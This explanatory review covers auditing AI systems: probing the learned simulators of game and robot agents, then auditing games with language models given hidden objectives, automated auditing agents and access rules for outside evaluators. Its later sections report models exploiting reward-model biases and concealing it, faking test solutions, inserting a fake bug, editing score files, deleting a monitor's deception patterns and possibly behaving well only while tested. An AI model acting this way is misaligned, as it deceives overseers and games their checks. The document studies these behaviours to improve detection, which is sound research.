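Some agents have a separate learned simulator that predicts what will follow an action, so an auditor can test those predictions directly instead of inferring them from the agent's choices. The auditor starts the simulator in a known situation, feeds it an action and compares its prediction with what really happens. For the drawer with three states and two actions, six tests would identify which of the 729 possible rules the simulator follows, provided that it always gives the same answer to the same test and the auditor can set and read its state. This makes its dynamics much easier to check than those of a language model, which has no separate simulator. But even if every prediction were correct, the tests wouldn't show which ones the agent acts on.

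### The parts of a learned simulator

A well-known example is DreamerV3, an agent from Google DeepMind that learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe its simulator with four main equations:

memory: h(t) = f( h(t−1), z(t−1), a(t−1) )

encoder: z(t) ~ q( z | h(t), x(t) )

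dynamics: ẑ(t) ~ p( z | h(t) )

decoder: x̂(t) ~ p( x | h(t), z(t) )

Here *x* is the image the agent receives, *a* is its action, and "~" means the value is a random sample. The encoder compresses the image into a code *z*. The memory *h* summarises earlier codes and actions. The dynamics predictor predicts the next code from the memory, without using the next image, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. Another part predicts rewards.

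In an imagined rollout, the simulator uses its own prediction ẑ in place of *z* at every step, so it receives no further information from the environment. Given five images and a list of actions, DreamerV3 could predict the next 45 frames. An auditor can carry out the same actions in the real environment and compare the resulting frames with the predicted ones.

The comparison is less direct when a simulator predicts only latent codes. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes these latent-space models from models that predict observations. Without a decoder, the auditor needs a probe to interpret the codes, and the probe can be wrong.

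### Two Atari simulators

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two simulators trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS converts each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next frame by diffusion, which gradually turns noise into an image. Zhang trained linear probes on 10,000 frames per game and took the true positions and scores from the console's memory. These were the best results on Breakout:

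| What the probe received | Ball, horizontal (R²) | Ball, vertical (R²) | Paddle (R²) | Score (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The seemingly perfect results for the paddle and the game score are weak evidence of what the simulators learned, because a probe could read both from the raw pixels. The results for the ball are more informative, but they probably exaggerate the gap, since a larger penalty on the probes' weights would have raised the negative probe scores to about zero.

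Most of IRIS's information about the ball also came from its encoder. A probe on the encoder's output reached 0.83 for horizontal position, and the transformer, which makes the predictions, added only 0.02. The probes show that IRIS encodes where the ball is, but they give little evidence about whether it can predict where the ball will go.

Zhang tested whether IRIS used these features by shifting its layer 5 activations along each probe's direction and measuring how much the next-token probabilities changed. Larger shifts changed the probabilities more, with correlations of at least 0.96. Shifting along the paddle probe's direction had about 16 times the effect of shifting along the ball probe's.

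This is weaker evidence than the edits to Othello-GPT's board, because Zhang reports no comparison with random directions and measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

### Errors in long rollouts

Small errors can grow during a rollout because each prediction becomes part of the input to the next. Suppose every step adds an error of 0.01 and multiplies the existing error by 1.2. After 15 steps, the total is

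0.01 × (1.2¹⁵ − 1) / 0.2 ≈ 0.72

If each step instead multiplies the existing error by 0.8, the total never exceeds 0.05. A single-step test would give both simulators the same score.

Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, measured this kind of loss in a simulator trained on driving. They trained a probe to detect obstacles from states that included the current camera image, then applied it to imagined states. The probe ranked a random state with an obstacle above a random state without one 85% of the time at first, but only 71% after 15 imagined steps.

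The paper attributes the whole decline to the dynamics because the probe stayed the same. But the imagined states may have encoded obstacles in a slightly different format that the probe was not trained to decode. The result also comes from a single training run.

### The same action, real and imagined

A simulator can predict a plausible future while getting the effect of an action wrong. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested this by making the same change to an action in the real environment and in the simulator. (The "real" environments were themselves physics simulations, whose outcomes are known exactly.)

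Vakalis first required a probe to read the relevant quantity from the simulator's encoding of real observations, and to detect the real effect of the changed action from the real outcome. Vakalis then compared that effect with the imagined one, five steps later. In the last column of this table, predicting that the change has no effect scores zero.

| Task and simulator | Current value (R²) | Effect read from real outcome (R²) | Imagined effect (R²) |
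|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, three LeWorldModel checkpoints | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, five PreJEPA models | Passed | About 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger Spin, three LeWorldModel runs | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

Cheetah is a simulated running robot, and the quantity was its torso speed. A simulator that got the size of every effect right but reversed every direction would score −3, and the LeWorldModel checkpoints scored even lower. Their activations still responded to the action, and the overall change pointed in nearly the right direction (cosine similarity 0.85–0.89). But the part of the change that encoded speed was almost unrelated to the true effect and 1.7–2.6 times too large. An auditor who compared only the overall change would have missed the failure.

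The probe worked poorly on Cheetah, explaining at most 20% of the variation in the effects even when it had the real outcomes. It worked much better on Finger Spin, where only one of three runs did worse than predicting no effect. But the more modest finding seems solid, because every simulator in the table was less accurate than the same probe applied to the real outcome.

Good reward predictions can't replace this test. Vakalis compared five sizes of another model, TD-MPC2, and found that the largest was nearly the best at predicting reward but the worst at predicting how actions changed the robot's state. It also performed very badly when used for planning.

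*WorldSimProbe* (Co, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested simulators that produce video of robots. It checked whether the robot in the video carried out the commanded movement and whether objects moved only when something touched them. Six open models were given more than 18,000 test cases with known outcomes, and they tended to respond too weakly to changes in a command. In one block-stacking task, a disturbance of 0.05 made the real attempt fail consistently, but one model predicted consistent failure only from 0.374 and another only from 1.78.

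The models also predicted contact that would not happen. When a scene looked as if the robot should move an object, but its commands ruled that out, the models passed the test only 38.6% of the time on average, compared with 75% when the object was just an extra one nearby. Their accuracy also fell when Co and colleagues used commands from a different task, which suggests that the models partly predicted what robots usually do in such scenes instead of what this robot's commands would make it do.

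### Following one edit through later predictions

These tests change the action, but *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed a simulator's internal representation once and followed the consequences. It studied three simulators (DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and the transformer-based STORM) on three tasks: the survival game Crafter, balancing a pole on a cart, and CoinRun.

Each simulator first made four predictions without interference. While it was making the next one, the researchers replaced some of its activations with those it would have computed from the real observation. It then continued alone for eight more steps. An unedited copy ran alongside it with the same actions and random noise. If *q*(*h*) is the accuracy of the prediction *h* steps after the edit, the two measures are

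immediate gain = q_edited(0) − q_unedited(0)

sustained gain = average of q_edited(h) − q_unedited(h) for h = 1 to 8

In one CoinRun example with STORM, the edit raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy had fallen to 70.0%, compared with 61.3% in the unedited copy, so the edit still helped but had lost most of its benefit. The researchers picked this example because it showed the decline clearly, so the averages are a better guide. Each cell below gives the immediate gain followed by the sustained gain, in percentage points.

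| Simulator | Crafter | Cart and pole | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | 15.2, then 10.8 | 6.0, then 9.0 | 7.6, then 4.1 |
| DreamerV3 | 2.7, then 1.2 | 0.5, then 0.9 | 1.1, then 1.2 |
| STORM | 8.3, then 3.6 | 12.1, then 8.9 | 6.2, then 3.4 |

The sustained gain was positive in all nine cases, but it was smaller than the immediate gain in six and larger in three. A growing gain doesn't necessarily mean the edited rollout was improving, because the unedited one may have been getting worse faster.

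These edits required the real observation, which an auditor correcting a simulator in use may not have. Yao and colleagues also tested ten methods that estimate the correction from training examples. In eight of the nine cases, even the best of these had a smaller sustained gain than the edit based on the real observation. Many had almost no effect, and some did delayed harm. One method lowered DIAMOND's accuracy on the cart and pole by 0.7 points immediately and by an average of 2.9 points over the next eight steps, so an auditor who checked only the edited prediction would have missed most of the damage.

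The researchers then restored parts of the edited simulator to their unedited values, one step after the edit, to see which part carried the effect forward. In DIAMOND, it was mainly the newest generated frame. In STORM, both the latest code and the stored history mattered. In DreamerV3, it was mainly the memory *h*. One edit improved DreamerV3's later predictions on the cart and pole by 4.95 points. Restoring the memory removed 4.68 of those points, while restoring the code removed 0.18.

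Information may be easiest to read in one part of a simulator but persist through another. In a separate study of DreamerV3, Vakalis could reliably read the quantity of interest from the probabilities the encoder assigns to possible codes, but not from the model's memory. The two studies measured different things, so they only suggest this pattern. If it holds, an auditor who relied on probes might monitor or edit the wrong part.

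Yao and colleagues had originally planned to use Breakout as well. They dropped it because their detector found the ball in 86.4% of DIAMOND's predicted frames, 5.1% of STORM's and none of DreamerV3's. (The STORM model came from an interrupted training run.)

### Good agents with bad simulators

An agent can play Pong well with a flawed simulator. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained five agents, including DreamerV3, DIAMOND and STORM. Four of them beat the game's built-in opponent by an average of 17.7 to 20.8 points, where 21 is the maximum. But when a separate policy controlled the paddle, all five simulators made obvious mistakes, such as losing the ball or reversing its direction for no reason.

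The researchers then froze each simulator and trained a new policy entirely inside it. All five new policies lost in the real game, by averages of 9.6 to 21 points. Each result comes from one trained agent, but a wider test covered four of the agents on 26 Atari games, and the new policies did worse in at least 22 games for each.

Lu and colleagues suggest that a simulator may need to be accurate only near the situations its agent currently visits, because training keeps updating it with real experience. They tested this by freezing the simulators partway through training while the policies kept learning. Performance clearly dropped in only two of the five agents, so this is at most part of the explanation.

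The result is consistent with the theorem that agents able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model. These agents had one goal per game, and whatever they learned about the ball could be in the policy instead of the simulator.

### Which predictions does the policy use?

DreamerV3 learns by imagining up to 16 steps ahead, but when it acts, its policy chooses an action from the current memory and code without looking ahead. An auditor could therefore find a serious error in an imagined future that has no effect on the deployed agent's next move, though the error might have shaped the policy during training. *Fast-WAM* (2026) describes a robot controller that similarly learns to predict video during training but generates none when it acts.

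Other agents do compare imagined futures before acting, but knowing what their simulators encode may not reveal how well they will plan. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compared four versions of a simulator on an object-pushing task. Probes read the state and actions about equally well from all four, with R² differing by no more than about 0.03, but task success ranged from 49% to 93%.

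A system may also generate informative predictions and then not use them. In *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026), a probe on a robot model's predicted futures ranked candidate actions slightly better than chance, with a correlation of 0.19. The model's own value estimator reached only 0.01.

The most direct way to find out whether a policy uses its predictions is to alter them and see whether its actions change. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on two robot controllers that generate a short imagined future and use it to choose actions. Mixing noise into the imagined future, at up to half strength, changed the actions by less than 1%. Reversing its order changed them by 2.3–2.4% on familiar tasks and by 12.8–14.4% under unfamiliar conditions, where the success rate also fell by 24 to 32 percentage points.

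The controllers evidently used their predictions, but mainly for the order of events. If an auditor had checked every detail of the predicted images, much of that work would have gone to details that barely affected the robots' actions.

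## How well do audits work, and what access do they need?

An auditor can check a learned simulator against the environment it imitates, but nobody has a comparable reference for a chat assistant. Researchers therefore train models, called model organisms, to have a hidden trait they choose. In an auditing game, an auditor who doesn't know the trait tries to find it, and the success rate over many attempts measures how well the auditor's methods work.

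### A false belief about training

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set up the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The planted trait concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used the same kind of model, the researchers first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on text that included documents about an invented academic paper, supposedly from Oxford. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models were said to share, such as favoring recipes with chocolate and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

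To win, the auditor has to find the root cause of the model's behavior, which is that it exploits what it believes are known errors in reward models. Noticing that the model puts chocolate in everything isn't enough. The game is a small test of auditing a world model because the researchers had planted in the model a false belief about its training environment.

Four human teams played the original game, with either black-box access (they could only query the model) or white-box access (they could also examine its internals). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the hidden objective. It also reports that in a later game, black-box access was not enough to identify the models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

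### Automated audits of the same model

A person can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but a language-model agent can start afresh every time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model being audited, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the root cause in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first hypotheses, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%.

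Combining the findings from several runs is difficult. If ten independent runs each have a 13% chance of success, there is a 75% chance that at least one will succeed, but someone still has to recognise the right report among the wrong ones.

Searching the training data and using interpretability tools were both key to winning, but the two methods overlapped. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but they failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the invented paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the autoencoder was mostly a complicated way of searching for incriminating text. Such a search would be much less useful with an ordinary model, whose unwanted trait might come from a handful of documents or from none in particular.

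The researchers repeated the game with a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder (NLA), both trained only on generic text. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditing agent because it had no information about the original game. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, gives the success rates for agents that could not search the training data.

| Training data the agent could search | Success without an NLA | Effect of adding an NLA |
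|---|---|---|
| None | Under 3% | Rose to 12–15% |
| Pretraining text only | Higher than with all the data | No benefit |
| All of it | Lower than with pretraining text only | Improved |

The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any of these conditions. It had latents for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. The NLA explanations sometimes mentioned that idea, and occasionally the Oxford study itself, most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply.

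The NLA could do this because its two parts started as copies of the altered model, so they contained what that model had learned from the invented paper. An auditor of a real model would need access to its weights to make such copies.

The agents also did worse when they had more data to search. Agents that could search all the data expected to find the cause in the later stages of training and mostly looked there, while those with only the pretraining text found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

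Even with an NLA, only 12–15% of audits succeeded. The NLA mainly helped the agents connect the odd behaviour to its cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases they found. The researchers had also trained it just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at the more usual depth, two-thirds of the way through, mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor who didn't know where to look could easily have chosen the wrong layer.

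### Reading "reward" and "fake" with the J-lens

The J-lens, which lists the words an activation disposes a model to say, can also detect this secret. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports readings at the start of the model's replies to three kinds of prompt: unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", requests that touch on a bias, such as a recipe for banana bread, and questions about the model itself. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words for all three kinds. Neither word appeared on any prompt in a version of the model without the planted objective. The logit lens found neither word when applied to the altered model at the same points.

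The second model organism came from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who trained a model on documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. The model learned to cheat often and began to misbehave in other ways too. Safety training then fixed its behaviour in chats but not in longer coding work.

The J-lens researchers gave 40 ordinary coding prompts to three checkpoints of this model and to a clean model. They made each reply begin with "I" and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" among the top ten words in the readout at that token. When a prompt asked for a function to validate credit card numbers, the clean model's readout contained words like "code" and "request", while the three checkpoints' readouts were full of words like "fake", "fraud" and "deliberately". Across all 40 prompts, the clean model showed essentially none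 of the deception words.

However, the words were already common after the model was trained on the documents, before it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. They became more common with reinforcement learning and less common after the safety training. So at the first checkpoint, the readout may reflect the content of the documents more than how the model would behave.

In both tests, the researchers also knew the trait when they chose which words to count. An auditor who didn't know it would have seen "reward" and "bias" in a list with "assistant", "chat" and "bot", and might have overlooked them. "Fake" is also ambiguous. It was prominent in Claude Opus 4.5 when the model correctly identified some search results as fabricated, which is close to the opposite of planning a deception. A matching clean model helps with both problems, because an auditor can look for any words that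 differ between the two models. A developer can often use an earlier checkpoint for this, but outside auditors may not have one.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Testing a method on one model organism can't show whether it works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each one in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, by training some copies on example conversations and others on 40,000 documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, some with examples of evasive answers alone and others with penalties for confessing as well. That makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

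The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and it had one additional tool in each condition. It investigated each model 16 times per tool and submitted ten guesses each time. An investigation succeeded if any of its guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many prompts for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
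| Many prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many prompts with the start of the model's reply already written | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools take the model out of its usual role as an assistant, in which it had learned to hide the behaviour, without examining its internals. A second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time, and when the agent had to write the prompts itself, these tools did no better than ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never used it.

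Tools that use the model's internals helped the agent with some models and hindered it with others. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models whose confessions the researchers had penalised. Some individual gains were large, though. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when specific laws came up. The agent noticed this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. It noticed in 15 runs with each of two prompting tools.

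The agent can also fail to use good evidence that a tool finds. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger agent might have followed the clue, so these scores depend on the agent's ability as well as the tools.

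### Do the results carry over to unplanned traits?

Success depended heavily on how researchers had planted and hidden the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest type of model and 22.2% of audits of the hardest. The easiest type had learned its behaviour from documents, and agents using the plain-text tool succeeded in 86.6% of audits of those models. The tool may have worked so well partly because it prompted the model to reproduce something like its training documents. Traits that arise unplanned usually have no documents describing them.

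Planted traits may also be easier to find because they are more concentrated in a model's internal representations. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training on a narrow subject changes a small, readable part of those representations, whereas a trait that emerged gradually might be more diffuse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also describes it as unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

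However, the researchers had trained these models to resist auditors, and many unwanted traits aren't hidden. For example, nobody had taught Claude Opus 4.6 to conceal its guesses about users' native languages. In that case, NLA explanations led researchers to the faulty training examples, which is probably the best evidence that the methods can work on an unplanned trait. Anthropic's earlier auditing agents also found unplanned behaviour in Claude 4, including a "spiritual bliss" state that some conversations drifted into. But we can't calculate a success rate from these cases, because nobody knows how many other traits the audits missed.

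An audit's success may depend more on whether a trait shows up in the model's written reasoning than on whether someone planted it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) measured how often models with planted biases explicitly used the bias in their reasoning when they gave a biased answer. This rate correlated with the success of audits that used only queries (0.79). If the same holds for natural traits, audits without access to a model's internals will mostly find traits that the model already writes about.

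### How often do audits raise false alarms?

AuditBench can't be used to answer this question, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and an agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Some of its tools clearly produced false leads. When steered towards honesty, models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating these false admissions.

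A better test of an audit includes some models that have no problem to find. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and included two benign versions. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur did so by deleting the patterns the monitor used to detect deception.

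An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge which of the five models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly. Bowman put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for the actual saboteurs and below 50% for each benign model. The benign models' probabilities were above zero because these models also behaved worse than Anthropic's released models. In one conversation, a benign model acting as a monitor gave a clearly false report.

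The automated agent alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It correctly flagged individual incriminating conversations, but obscured this evidence when it averaged the scores and summarised thousands of conversations. Bowman found the other two by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

Five models are too few to estimate error rates. An auditor with only a 37% chance of catching each saboteur would still catch all three about 5% of the time, and one with a 78% chance of wrongly flagging each benign model would still clear both about 5% of the time. The saboteurs were also easy to catch because nobody had trained them to hide. A model that detected that it was being tested might have behaved well until the audit was over.

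An audit's false alarm rate matters most when the trait it looks for is rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 models are saboteurs, and an audit catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the rest. Only nine of its roughly 59 alarms, or 15%, will be correct. An alarm is then a reason to investigate further rather than proof of sabotage, and the investigation may need more access than the audit did.

### What each level of access allows

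*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can query the model and read its outputs, sometimes including its reasoning. Grey-box access adds token probabilities, some internal activations and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. White-box access adds full access to activations and gradients, including the ability to change the model's internal states.

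Access labels are not standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts custom fine-tuning in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, together with training data, source code and internal documents. Listing what an auditor can do is therefore clearer than relying on the labels. For a world model, each kind of access lets an auditor answer roughly the following questions.

| Access | Questions it can help answer |
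|---|---|
| Queries | Does the model break known rules on the inputs tried? What does it report when asked? |
| Token probabilities | Does it allow the same continuations after different routes to the same state? |
| Fine-tuning | What does it infer from a few new examples? |
| Reading activations | Is a feature present, and how prominent is it? |
| Changing activations | Does the model use the feature for this behaviour? |
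| Weights | What might its activations encode that nobody thought to look for? |
| Training data | Where did a feature or a belief come from? |

These are not strict minimums. An auditor can estimate a token's probability by asking the same question many times, though this is impractical for rare tokens. Access to activations is enough to train a probe or a sparse autoencoder, but computing a J-lens also requires gradients, and training an NLA requires copies of the whole model.

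More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for a lack of another. An auditor with all of a model's weights can find out that it uses a feature, but may not be able to tell whether the feature came from a faulty batch of training examples. An auditor with the training data might find a false claim in it that the model never learned.

Deeper access carries risks for the developer. Even token probabilities can reveal the size of some of a model's layers, and gradients make it easier to reconstruct more of the model. But the developer can provide deeper access without handing over the weights. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could work on site or send requests to the developer's servers through a special interface, which could let them run a probe or edit an activation.

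A developer can also share more or less information about the training data. It might only list the topics it excluded, or it could let evaluators run their own searches of the data under supervision. Of these, only the searches would have helped much in the auditing game, where the agents won by searching for phrases like "reward model".

### What developers publish

Developers report many of their test results in system cards, which they publish with new models. Anthropic's cards now include some evidence from models' internal states. For instance, the card for Claude Mythos Preview described the script in which the model set a false variable, along with the NLA explanations that suggested a motive.

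The J-lens researchers also reexamined conversations from the audit of Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert a fake one, which it would present as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readout at the comma where the model changed its plan, and "fake" appeared as it wrote "add", before it had written anything that suggested deception. In another, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead, and "manipulation" appeared while it wrote the false numbers.

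These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the same words appear in innocent conversations. Independent evaluators could in principle find out if developers gave them enough access.

### What outside evaluators get

In the European Union, the main document is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies that sign it commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models, along with information and time. The Code allows "appropriate" to mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but doesn't specify what any of these involves.

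Charnock and colleagues propose interpreting best practice as black-box access with minimal information, which they think might suit a minor update. The state of the art would mean grey-box access, for models with significantly greater capabilities, and the innovative option would mean white-box access. If regulators accepted this reading, a company could in some cases comply without letting any outsider examine what its model represents. AEF-1, a separate proposed standard for evaluations, requires "sufficient technical access" for whatever property is being tested. That would be a stronger requirement for an audit of a world model, but evaluators and developers would still have to settle what is sufficient.

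The Code is more specific about time, listing at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests, but they usually don't have time to design new ones, repeat failed ones or investigate odd results. If they have longer, though, the developer may change the model before release, so the version they tested may not be the one released.

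In the United States, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have often arranged outside assessments that no law required. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, found that third parties could often only query the models, and that developers still decided what access to allow. Access to models' internals, training data and internal test results was very limited.

Developers sometimes give evaluators a short assurance instead of their internal test results. When METR, an independent evaluator, tested one of OpenAI's models, the company confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict its own. This gave METR some reason to trust its own conclusions, but no way to check OpenAI's internal tests or look for problems that both had missed.
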